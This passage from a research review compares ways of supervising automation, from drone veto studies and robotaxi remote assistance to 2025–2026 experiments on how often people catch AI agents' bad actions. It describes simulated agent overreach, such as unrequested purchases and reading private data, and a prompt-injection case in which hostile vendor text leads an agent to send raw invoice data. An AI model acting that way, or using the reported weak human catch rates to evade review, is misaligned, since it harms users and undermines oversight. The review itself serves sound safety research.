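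Headquarters sometimes took a target off the list during a session and announced this in a red message with a sound. Participants who missed the message could destroy something they should have spared. This happened eight times, seven of them in the busy session, and the difference between the sessions was significant. The manual and veto versions had more of these errors than the other two, but the difference between versions was far from significant. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) give a p-value of 0.878 in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, the full technical report on the experiment. In their summary, they nonetheless write that the veto version had "a greater number of catastrophic events", without mentioning that the manual version did too.

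Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the veto users showed automation bias, which means accepting a computer's choice without looking for evidence against it. They argue that these users understood the current situation best and still let the drones fire on the wrong targets. But the technical report gives reason to doubt the measure of understanding. Participants' answers to on-screen questions did not agree with an observer's ratings, so the researchers used only the ratings. An operator's rating fell when a drone sat idle at a target because the operator had forgotten to fire. Veto users could hardly lose points that way, because the software fired for them. Manual users also hit wrong targets, even though they had no automated firing to defer to.

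Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may be unacceptable for releasing weapons but may suit reconnaissance. This advice is sensible given how bad a wrong shot would be, but the experiment can't show that a veto makes wrong shots more common.

The technical report has stronger evidence about attention. Drones often waited for the operator, and 63% of the waiting time in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one occurred because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed anything. Operators who had more of these lapses scored much lower (a correlation of −0.89). One overloaded participant tried to watch all four drones, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Another dealt with two drones at a time and missed three targets.

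### Where approval did better, and where a veto did

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared approval, known as management by consent, with a veto and with manual control. Their participants controlled up to four simulated vehicles in a search for targets. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that management by consent clearly outperformed the other two. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that it also gave operators the best awareness of the situation and the most trust in the system.

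Ruff and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004, but two accounts of it, both with Cummings as lead author, conflict. Cummings and Mitchell write that it found no difference between the arrangements, while Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite it together with the 2002 study as evidence for consent. The follow-up therefore can't be counted as either confirming the 2002 result or failing to repeat it.

A veto did well in an experiment on avoiding collisions. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern had six licensed pilots fly a simulated drone through the crowded airspace around Los Angeles. The pilots occasionally received alerts to climb or descend. In two versions of the controls, they entered the new altitude by hand. In the veto version, the software prepared the change, showed buttons to accept or reject it, and made the change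 if the pilot didn't respond within five seconds.

Pilots took 3.5 seconds on average to respond in the veto version, compared with 10.8 and 12.2 seconds in the manual versions. They complied correctly with 90% of the alerts, compared with 74% and 64%. Some of that advantage was built into the design, because a pilot who did nothing still complied. The prepared change was also always right, so the experiment measured how fast pilots accept good advice but didn't test whether they would stop bad advice.

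The two tasks call for opposite defaults when the operator doesn't respond. If two aircraft are converging, the software should act, because doing nothing is the dangerous choice. It should hold back when a drone is about to fire, since waiting usually does less harm than a mistake. Most consequential actions by software agents, such as deleting records or sending money, are more like the drone case, though shutting off a compromised account during an attack is closer to the collision case.

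A veto also depends on what the screen shows. Porat and colleagues asked five experienced operators to monitor the health of five drones. With a separate page of numbers for each drone and a paper checklist, checking one drone took five minutes. When the researchers put all the drones on one screen and marked abnormal values, the time fell to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults early, after about five seconds on average. Finding the cause of a fault took 13 minutes on average with the old display, and the new display did not change that. A 30-second countdown would have given these operators time to notice a fault but not to find its cause.

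### Approving the wrong answer

During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that Patriot was operating under a veto, with about 15 seconds for its operators to stop a launch. They treat the case as an example of automation bias, but also note that the displays were confusing and often incorrect and that the operators lacked training. Either problem could have made the veto ineffective even if the operators had been alert and sceptical.

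Asking for approval doesn't remove the bias. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a system by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) in which combat drones proposed plans and an operator accepted, rejected or replaced them. The proposals were usually right, and operators fell into the habit of accepting them. At higher levels of automation, more strikes hit things that were not targets.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured how often people approve a wrong action. They had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen students worked unaided, and the other 42 had software that named the fault. These 42 were split into three equal groups. The first group got only the diagnosis. The second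 also got a list of steps to carry out. The third worked under per-action approval, where the software showed its diagnosis and plan, then carried out the plan once the student confirmed it.

The software gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one. In the approval group, 5 of the 14 students confirmed the wrong diagnosis. In the other two groups with software, 6 and 7 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the differences between the three groups were not significant. Among the students who worked unaided, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. The students with software could have done so too, because they had the same training and readings, and the experimenters had told them that the software could be wrong and that they should check it.

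The approval group's catch rate was therefore 64%, close to the 60% assumed for per-action approval in the database example. This is weak support for the assumption, because with 14 people and one fault, the 95% range runs from about 35% to 87%. The students also did the work for two sessions in a laboratory, while someone who supervises an agent may do it for months.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, and Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. A log showing that a reviewer opened the right file before clicking "allow" is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer checked it.

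Students in the approval group also skipped the hardest check more often than the other students did. This check, which the most complex faults required, was to try an adjustment and watch what happened. For simple faults, students in every group looked at nearly all the readings they needed. An agent's user is in a similar position to students facing the complex faults when the only way to check a command is to run it on a test copy first.

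Manzey and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with the same kind of task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the software. People who had never seen the software fail, for example during training, relied on it more. This suggests showing reviewers some deliberately wrong requests before they start, although the evidence comes from fault diagnosis in a laboratory, not from permission prompts.

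### Taking over after a failure

People who watch a machine do a job can lose track of what it is doing and get out of practice, so they do badly when they suddenly have to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Manzey and colleagues tested for it by removing the software in the final part of their experiment. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves kept the oxygen supply in range better than they had at the start, while students who had only approved repairs did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe this evidence as weak, and the groups did not differ in how accurately they diagnosed faults.

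Across 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, more automation on average improved routine performance and worsened performance after a breakdown. The trade-off was sharpest where the software went from describing a situation to choosing what to do about it. There were many exceptions, and Cummings and Mitchell's drone scores did not show even the routine benefit.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether some middle amount of automation avoids the problem. Manzey and colleagues cite Endsley and Kaber (1999) among the studies suggesting that it does, because people stay involved enough to keep their skills and follow events. They cite Lorenz and colleagues (2002) as contrary evidence. In that experiment, one version of the software advised on repairs and another carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. Operators with the veto version recovered better after a complete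 breakdown, apparently because they spent more time checking the software's diagnoses. But that version gave them a fixed period in which to check, so the two groups worked under different time pressure, and Manzey and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret.

If Lorenz and colleagues are right, the outcome depends on how people use the time that automation frees. A programmer who spends it reading the agent's changes will be able to repair the program when the agent breaks it. If the programmer starts three more agents instead, there will be more programs to repair, and the programmer probably won't be able to repair them.

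### When the signal is slow

Distance can rule out both per-action approval and a veto. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. If the delay is 10 minutes each way and people on Earth want to see the result of each command before they approve the next, thirty commands would take at least 10 hours, not counting time to think. With the same delay, a veto would also be too slow, because an order to stop would reach a rover at least 20 minutes after it sent a picture of a hazard ahead.

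Controllers typically send a Mars rover commands for a whole Martian day at a time. They plan the sequence from the latest images and measurements and check it on Earth before sending it. The rover carries it out and returns its results, which the controllers use to plan the next sequence. This is batched approval, but much stricter than most plan approval for software agents. The controllers settle most of the commands in advance instead of approving a general description, and they set limits, such as a maximum tilt, at which the rover must stop and wait for instructions.

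A software agent's delay usually comes from its user, not the network. A user who checks prompts every two hours takes longer to answer than a signal takes to go to Mars and back. Batching, exact commands and stopping conditions make sense for such a user for the same reason they do for a rover.

### Robotaxis that ask for help

A robotaxi does its ordinary driving under full delegation. When it can't proceed or is unsure how to, it sends a request to a remote assistant. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That month Senator Edward Markey began an investigation and sent questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

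Remote assistants mostly advise vehicles rather than drive them. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's assistants can, for example, tell a driverless truck about an unusual road closure, but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. May Mobility's reply, which Markey's office published with Interiano's, describes something closer to per-action approval. The company's vehicles can propose a manoeuvre outside their pre-approved behaviour for an assistant to approve, though the vehicle may still reject, adjust or delay the assistant's guidance. Unlike the others, Tesla allows its assistants to drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour.

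If nobody answers, the vehicle is supposed to make itself safe. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck would, for instance, pull off the freeway. The vehicle therefore holds back the critical decision when it gets no answer, as in the nuclear industry's "operation by exception". Senator Markey's office objects that this assumes a vehicle can always reach a safe place without help, even when it has asked for help because it can't understand the scene.

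The office also criticises the companies' communication delays. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for the half who work abroad. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice.

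Network delay is probably the smaller part of the wait. Markey had also asked how long a vehicle waits before a person starts to deal with its request, and the published figures don't cover that. Kenny and Fern's pilots took 3.5 seconds on average to accept or reject a ready-made change, even though they were already watching the screen. A car moving at 30 miles per hour travels 4 metres in 300 milliseconds and 47 metres in 3.5 seconds.

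All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants help. Interiano says only that the frequency varies. May Mobility argues that its rate changes quickly as its technology improves and that figures from different companies aren't comparable. Waymo's staffing implies a very rough upper limit on the rate. If all 3,000 of its vehicles were on the road and each request took an assistant one minute, 70 assistants could answer 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per vehicle. The true rate could be far lower, and we can't tell from staffing how often the assistants are wrong. Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Interiano repeats that Aurora's assistants only advise, but doesn't say whether any such incidents had occurred.

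Senator Markey's office, citing the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that in one error that became public, a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The companies had told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence, which Waymo does not require of its overseas staff, and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but it answers neither question.

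One case can't establish an error rate, but it exposes a weakness in the design. The companies describe two safeguards, a person who advises the car and a car that rejects bad advice. These work best when the person and the car make different mistakes. A car that asks for help because it can't interpret a scene is poorly equipped to notice that the answer is wrong, so the second safeguard is weakest when the car depends on the first. The remote assistant sees only the situations that the car finds difficult, and so can't correct the car when it confidently misreads a scene and doesn't ask for help.

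Software agents that decide when to consult a user have both weaknesses. An agent that asks "Is this the test database?" will probably accept a hurried "yes". The harness can provide a check that is more independent of the agent and the user, for instance by comparing the database's address with a list of production systems.

### From vehicles to software agents

The findings about people probably carry over to AI agents better than the numbers do. In Manzey and colleagues' study, approving a long run of correct proposals made students worse at spotting a wrong one, and that result isn't specific to oxygen valves. Drone operators' trouble noticing which drone needed them should also be familiar to anyone who runs several coding agents in separate windows.

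A veto over every command is impractical at a coding agent's normal pace, though it could work for a few consequential commands. In the veto version of the drone experiment, the software had at most 19 targets to arm for and fire at in half an hour, so the operator had at most 38 actions to veto, or about one every 47 seconds. A coding agent that runs a command every five seconds runs 360 in the same time. If each command had to wait through a 30-second countdown, the agent could run only 60, and the user would still have more to watch than the drone operators did.

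The people also differ in their training and working conditions. Aurora screens and trains its remote assistants, limits distractions such as personal devices in their workspace, and tells them to leave their desks during breaks. It records every session so that it can study mistakes. Most people who approve an agent's commands have had no training for it and are trying to do something else at the same time. They may well catch a smaller share of errors than professional operators do, even though a text command is easier to inspect than a video of a junction.

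A software agent can usually wait for approval before it acts, whereas a car in traffic can't stop for an hour while someone decides what it should do. A request to delete a folder can stay on the screen overnight, and the only loss is time. For actions like this, per-action approval is safer in software than on the road.

Software has no general equivalent of pulling over. An agent that stops partway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in both and others in neither. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all, so the agent can stop safely if all the changes are in that one database. However, a transaction can't undo an email the agent has already sent to those customers.

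## Experiments with people who review AI agents

In 2025 and 2026, several teams measured how often people catch AI agents' errors when reviewing commands, purchases, emails and finished programs. The share of bad actions that people stopped ranged from about 14% to 76%. A promise that "a human reviews every action" therefore means little unless you know what the human sees and how many prompts they have already handled.

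### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest of these experiments appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that the company's coding agent would by default stop asking users to approve each action. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they worked in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving did no harm, because the swap changed only the text on the screen. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

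Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way. When Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, the automated reviewer that was about to replace most of the prompts, it blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. This is the most direct experimental evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to examine each prompt less carefully as prompts accumulate. Unlike the rise in approvals in *Habituation at the Gate*, this decline can't be due to better code, because the planted command was dangerous whenever it appeared. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random, so the late group may have contained more people who never read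 prompts. Someone who approves everything at a glance may reach 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them.

Testers caught roughly 5% after 50 prompts, which is the break-even rate in the database example without rollback. If the company's employee caught 13.6% instead of the assumed 60%, per-action approval would cost $9,140 a week, not much less than the $10,000 for full delegation. With backups that recover 90% of each loss, per-action approval at the same catch rate would cost $1,364 and full delegation $1,000, so the company would do better to drop the prompts.

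Adding a person behind the automated reviewer would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The artificial setting could have biased the human figure in either direction. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so some may have been more willing to approve a command that would wipe only a disposable test environment. A programmer whose own work is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and users approve nearly all prompts in ordinary work too.

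Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it built the reviewer that did so well and published the comparison to support a change to its own product. It doesn't list the dangerous commands. Its article calls the participants "paid professional testers", but a chart caption calls them "paid developers". The caption is quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a software developer's blog post about the announcement. Willison accepts that constantly asking for approval doesn't keep people safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate tests against hostile instructions hidden in files and web pages.

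The published results don't include how many harmless commands either reviewer refused, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, only an enormous bias could reverse a ranking of 89% against 13.6%. The 13.6% figure is less certain than the ranking because it comes from one pool of testers and one unpublished set of commands.

### Prompts, filters and standing rules

Anthropic compared a person and a machine under the same grade of delegation, since each judged one command at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment from the same month that compared different arrangements. The analysis covered 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport.

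The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's goals required. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for or authorised. For instance, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, to read the user's bank transactions and to permanently delete an old timesheet. Every participant saw the same plain description of each action, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

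One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a language model had judged each action in advance. The harness ran the actions that the model allowed and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

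| Arrangement | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review with escalation | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% (97 of 245) | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimates that the rules blocked 20 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3 to 26). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but the adjusted time saving of 13 seconds could easily be due to chance (interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost).

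The rules had so little effect because participants mostly put off deciding. They set 114 of their 140 rules (81%) to "ask", which sent the decision back to a permission prompt. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions (67%) that these prompts showed them. The group that reviewed every action separately let through only 40%.

Part of that difference comes from selection, because someone strongly opposed to an assistant reading private messages would have chosen "never" and not seen the prompt. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less in total, because the total includes everything that "never" stopped. The experiment doesn't show why people who had written rules were so willing to approve.

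The rules worked better when participants chose "allow" or "never" instead of "ask". These rules covered 46 overreach actions and blocked 31 (67%), although the people who wrote them may have been more cautious to begin with. Reluctance to choose either one is understandable. An "allow" rule for spending would have let the agent buy both the airport ride that the user wanted and the lounge pass that nobody had requested, while a "never" rule would have blocked both. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but participants couldn't know this beforehand, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

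People may be more willing to commit to a lasting rule when it is narrow. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, gave 16 people prompts that offered lasting permission within limits, such as searching one folder or emailing certain files to certain recipients. People granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as permissions for a whole tool, and 15 of the 16 preferred the arrangement. These results show what people chose and liked, not how much harm the limits prevented.

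Automated review could do better than the middle row of the table suggests. The model flagged all 7 overreach actions and 3 of the 11 required ones, so every failure in that group came from a person approving an action the model had flagged. If the harness had blocked the flagged actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions. The filter also reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10, but the people who answered them caught no more overreach than those who saw all 18. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fewer prompts improve attention, since even 18 prompts are too few to tire most people.

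The groups were not fully randomised. Yan assigned the first 100 people at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone because it was too small. Among the 94 participants from the first phase with usable data, standing rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than per-action approval (interval 10 to 40). The later recruitment is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although only 16 of these 94 people used standing rules.

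The simulation took about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at risk. It counted any action the task didn't call for as overreach, even if the participant was happy to have it done. Thirty of the 34 people in the per-action approval group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was not reckless. Excluding that call raises the group's catch rate to 68%. Participants' sense of control did not indicate how well they caught overreach, since ratings were high in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them.

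### Why one group caught 14% and another 60%

Yan's participants caught more than four times as large a share under per-action approval as Anthropic's testers did, even though the testers were professionals and Yan's participants had no background in software. Fatigue can explain little of the gap, because the testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

A more likely explanation is that the two groups were doing different jobs. The testers had coding work to finish, and every prompt interrupted it, while Yan's participants had little to do except decide. Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions about when they would want an assistant to act, ask first or hold back, which may have made them more wary. Fault diagnosis was also a central part of the job for Manzey and colleagues' students, who caught 64%.

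The prompts also differed in how easy they were to understand. A person reading a shell command has to work out what it will do, but "buy a $25 airport lounge pass" is immediately clear. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the display affects people's judgments. They assigned 80 volunteers to four displays, 20 to each, and had everyone judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

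Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hostile text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the reviewer can catch the problem only by knowing what is in the file and remembering that the user had asked for just the totals to be sent.

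People caught 45% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action. Exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log raised it to 68%. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but combined them into one statement of what the action would do, with links to the evidence. People who used it caught 76%, though Hossain and colleagues can't rule out chance for this last gain (8 points after adjustment, interval −4 to 20). The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the combined statement. People also approved fewer legitimate requests with the combined statement (86%) than with the short description (92%).

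On average, half of the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe. In Yan's experiment 7 of 18 actions were overreach, while Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session. People who keep seeing bad requests have reason to watch for more, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare. But Manzey and colleagues' students did fairly well even though only one diagnosis in 19 was wrong. And in Yan's automated-review group, 7 of every 10 prompts concerned overreach, yet people caught no more of it than the group where 7 of 18 did. Rarity may matter mostly when people are busy with something else and have stopped expecting trouble.

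Yan's participants could refuse the lounge pass just because they didn't want to pay for it, and the refusal counted as a catch even if they hadn't noticed that the pass went beyond the task. But they approved 94% of the required actions, so they weren't simply refusing everything.

No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much of the gap each one explains. Someone estimating a catch rate should therefore start from the rate in the most similar experiment. That means Anthropic's 13.6% for technical commands that interrupt a programmer's work, and Yan's 60% for occasional plain-language questions about money or private data.

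### Checking finished work

A person who lets an agent work alone can still check the result before relying on it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that tested how well people do this. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents. The agent browsed the web and left a record of its steps, with explanations and screenshots.

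In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three of the participants in those attempts noticed.

The second study tested three summaries of the agent's record. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

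In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new display with the original one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. Participants who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the small gain came entirely from accepting more of the right ones.

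When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old. The study had so few participants that the interval for this increase barely excludes zero, and the interval for the time saving includes zero. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so they also ticked requirements that the agent had wrongly reported meeting. These false ticks could well make people more confident without making them more accurate.

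Confidence was no better a guide for programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

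Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 usable cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect. It also stayed high in the second half of the session, after they had seen how their first three programs performed.

Participants did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but the extra work often failed to expose the defect. One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases and recognised the defect in 30 of those. In the other five,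 they misread the evidence, as many of Manzey and colleagues' students had.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Dissanayake and colleagues detected no effect of experience with agents. The share of defects fixed varied even more between tasks, from 8% in the hardest to 75% in the easiest, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

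Feedback may help too. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing their results, though practice could also explain the improvement. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people. If the pattern is real, showing reviewers a few deliberately wrong requests during training wouldn't be enough, and the harness would have to keep inserting them afterwards.

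### The comparisons still missing

These experiments cover the four grades unevenly. The table gives the catch rate of people unless it states otherwise.

| Experiment | Grade tested | What people judged | Share of bad actions or results caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Per-action approval | Commands from a coding agent | 13.6%; automated reviewer 89% |
| Yan | Per-action approval, with and without an automated filter | Everyday actions in plain language | 53.9% with the filter, 59.6% without |
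| Yan | Batched approval through standing rules | The same actions | 39.6%, including actions that the rules blocked |
| Hossain and colleagues | Per-action approval with four displays | Office and purchasing actions | 45% to 76% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Batched approval of finished code | Short Python programs | 39% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Full delegation, checked afterwards | Answers found on the web | 54% |

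Only Yan measured catch rates under two grades in the same experiment, and most of the standing rules turned back into per-action approval. None of these experiments tested how many harmful actions people stop when they approve a written plan, compared with approving each step. None compared the harm an agent does under full delegation with the harm the same agent does under approval.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared the time people took when they checked an agent's work during a task with the time they took when they checked only at the end. The 48 participants monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. They finished 13.5% faster when the agent stopped for confirmation at intervals chosen to save time, and 39 of them preferred these stops to a single check at the end. Early checks save time because one wrong step can spoil all the later ones. Participants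 could always go back and repair an error, so the result does not measure safety when an agent sends a payment or an email that nobody can recall.

The supervisory veto is the least tested grade. A search found no experiment in which a software agent announces an action, counts down and lets a person cancel it, though one may exist. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions but does not test it.

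The nearest experiment is in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025). Each of 22 people did eight tasks on imitation shopping, social media and video sites, then supervised recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing eight others. Each site contained one manipulative design, such as a box ticked in advance to share the user's data. People could pause the recording or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent, and letting the recording play counted as approval. By the published rates, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising the agent than when doing the task themselves in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in 4 and less often in 2.

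Much of this success may be due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it had resisted these designs best when working alone. The five designs that most often worked on its supervisors were the ones where it had stopped to ask its user for confirmation in the earlier test. The supervisors therefore did worst in situations closer to prior approval than to a veto. They also tended to look only where the agent was looking, and reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* included no countdown and no group that supervised the same agent under prior approval, so it can't show whether a veto or prior approval is safer.

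A stop button without a countdown can also leave people unsure when to check the agent. In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight people had this problem with an agent that they could take over at any time. They had to keep watching it or risk missing an error, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating.

A countdown would tell people when to look, but it would have to give them enough time to judge what they see. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took more than 30 seconds with each of the two displays that worked best. With a 30-second countdown like the one in Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulator, the agent would have acted before people made at least half of those decisions.

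## Records of how deployed agents are supervised

Outside experiments, users choose how much an agent may do without asking, and they can change this at any time. Vendors' logs cover far more people than any experiment, and they show programmers moving away from approving each action. The logs are much weaker evidence on whether this is safe, because nobody plants dangerous commands in real work and counts how many get through.

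### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the agent asked for approval of each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

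The new and experienced users may be different people. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted to leave the agent unattended from the beginning.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic, which opposes rules requiring approval of every action, interprets these figures as a sign of active monitoring. That would mean experienced users had moved from approving each action to supervising the agent and stopping it when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same study that experienced users "don't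 intervene much more often".

Users who interrupt the agent instead of answering permission prompts may intervene less often than before. Refusing a prompt can also stop the agent, and in Anthropic's later data users refused about 3% of prompts. At that rate, a turn with ten prompts has a 26% chance of at least one refusal, if refusals are independent. A user who replaces those prompts with a 9% chance of interrupting the turn intervenes less often. Refusals probably cluster, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean a rise in supervision.

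Many interruptions were unrelated to danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many turns needed correcting, so the share of errors that users catch is unknown.

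The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 12% were to request passwords or other access. These questions help the agent do what the user wants, but they can't replace prompts that the harness enforces.

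The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January, after which the figure fell somewhat. The logs record how long the agent worked but not whether anyone was watching. Some later runs were certainly unattended, so no one could veto the agent's actions as it worked. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

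Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Because the model fails the other half, the estimate is a poor guide to how long anyone should leave it unsupervised.

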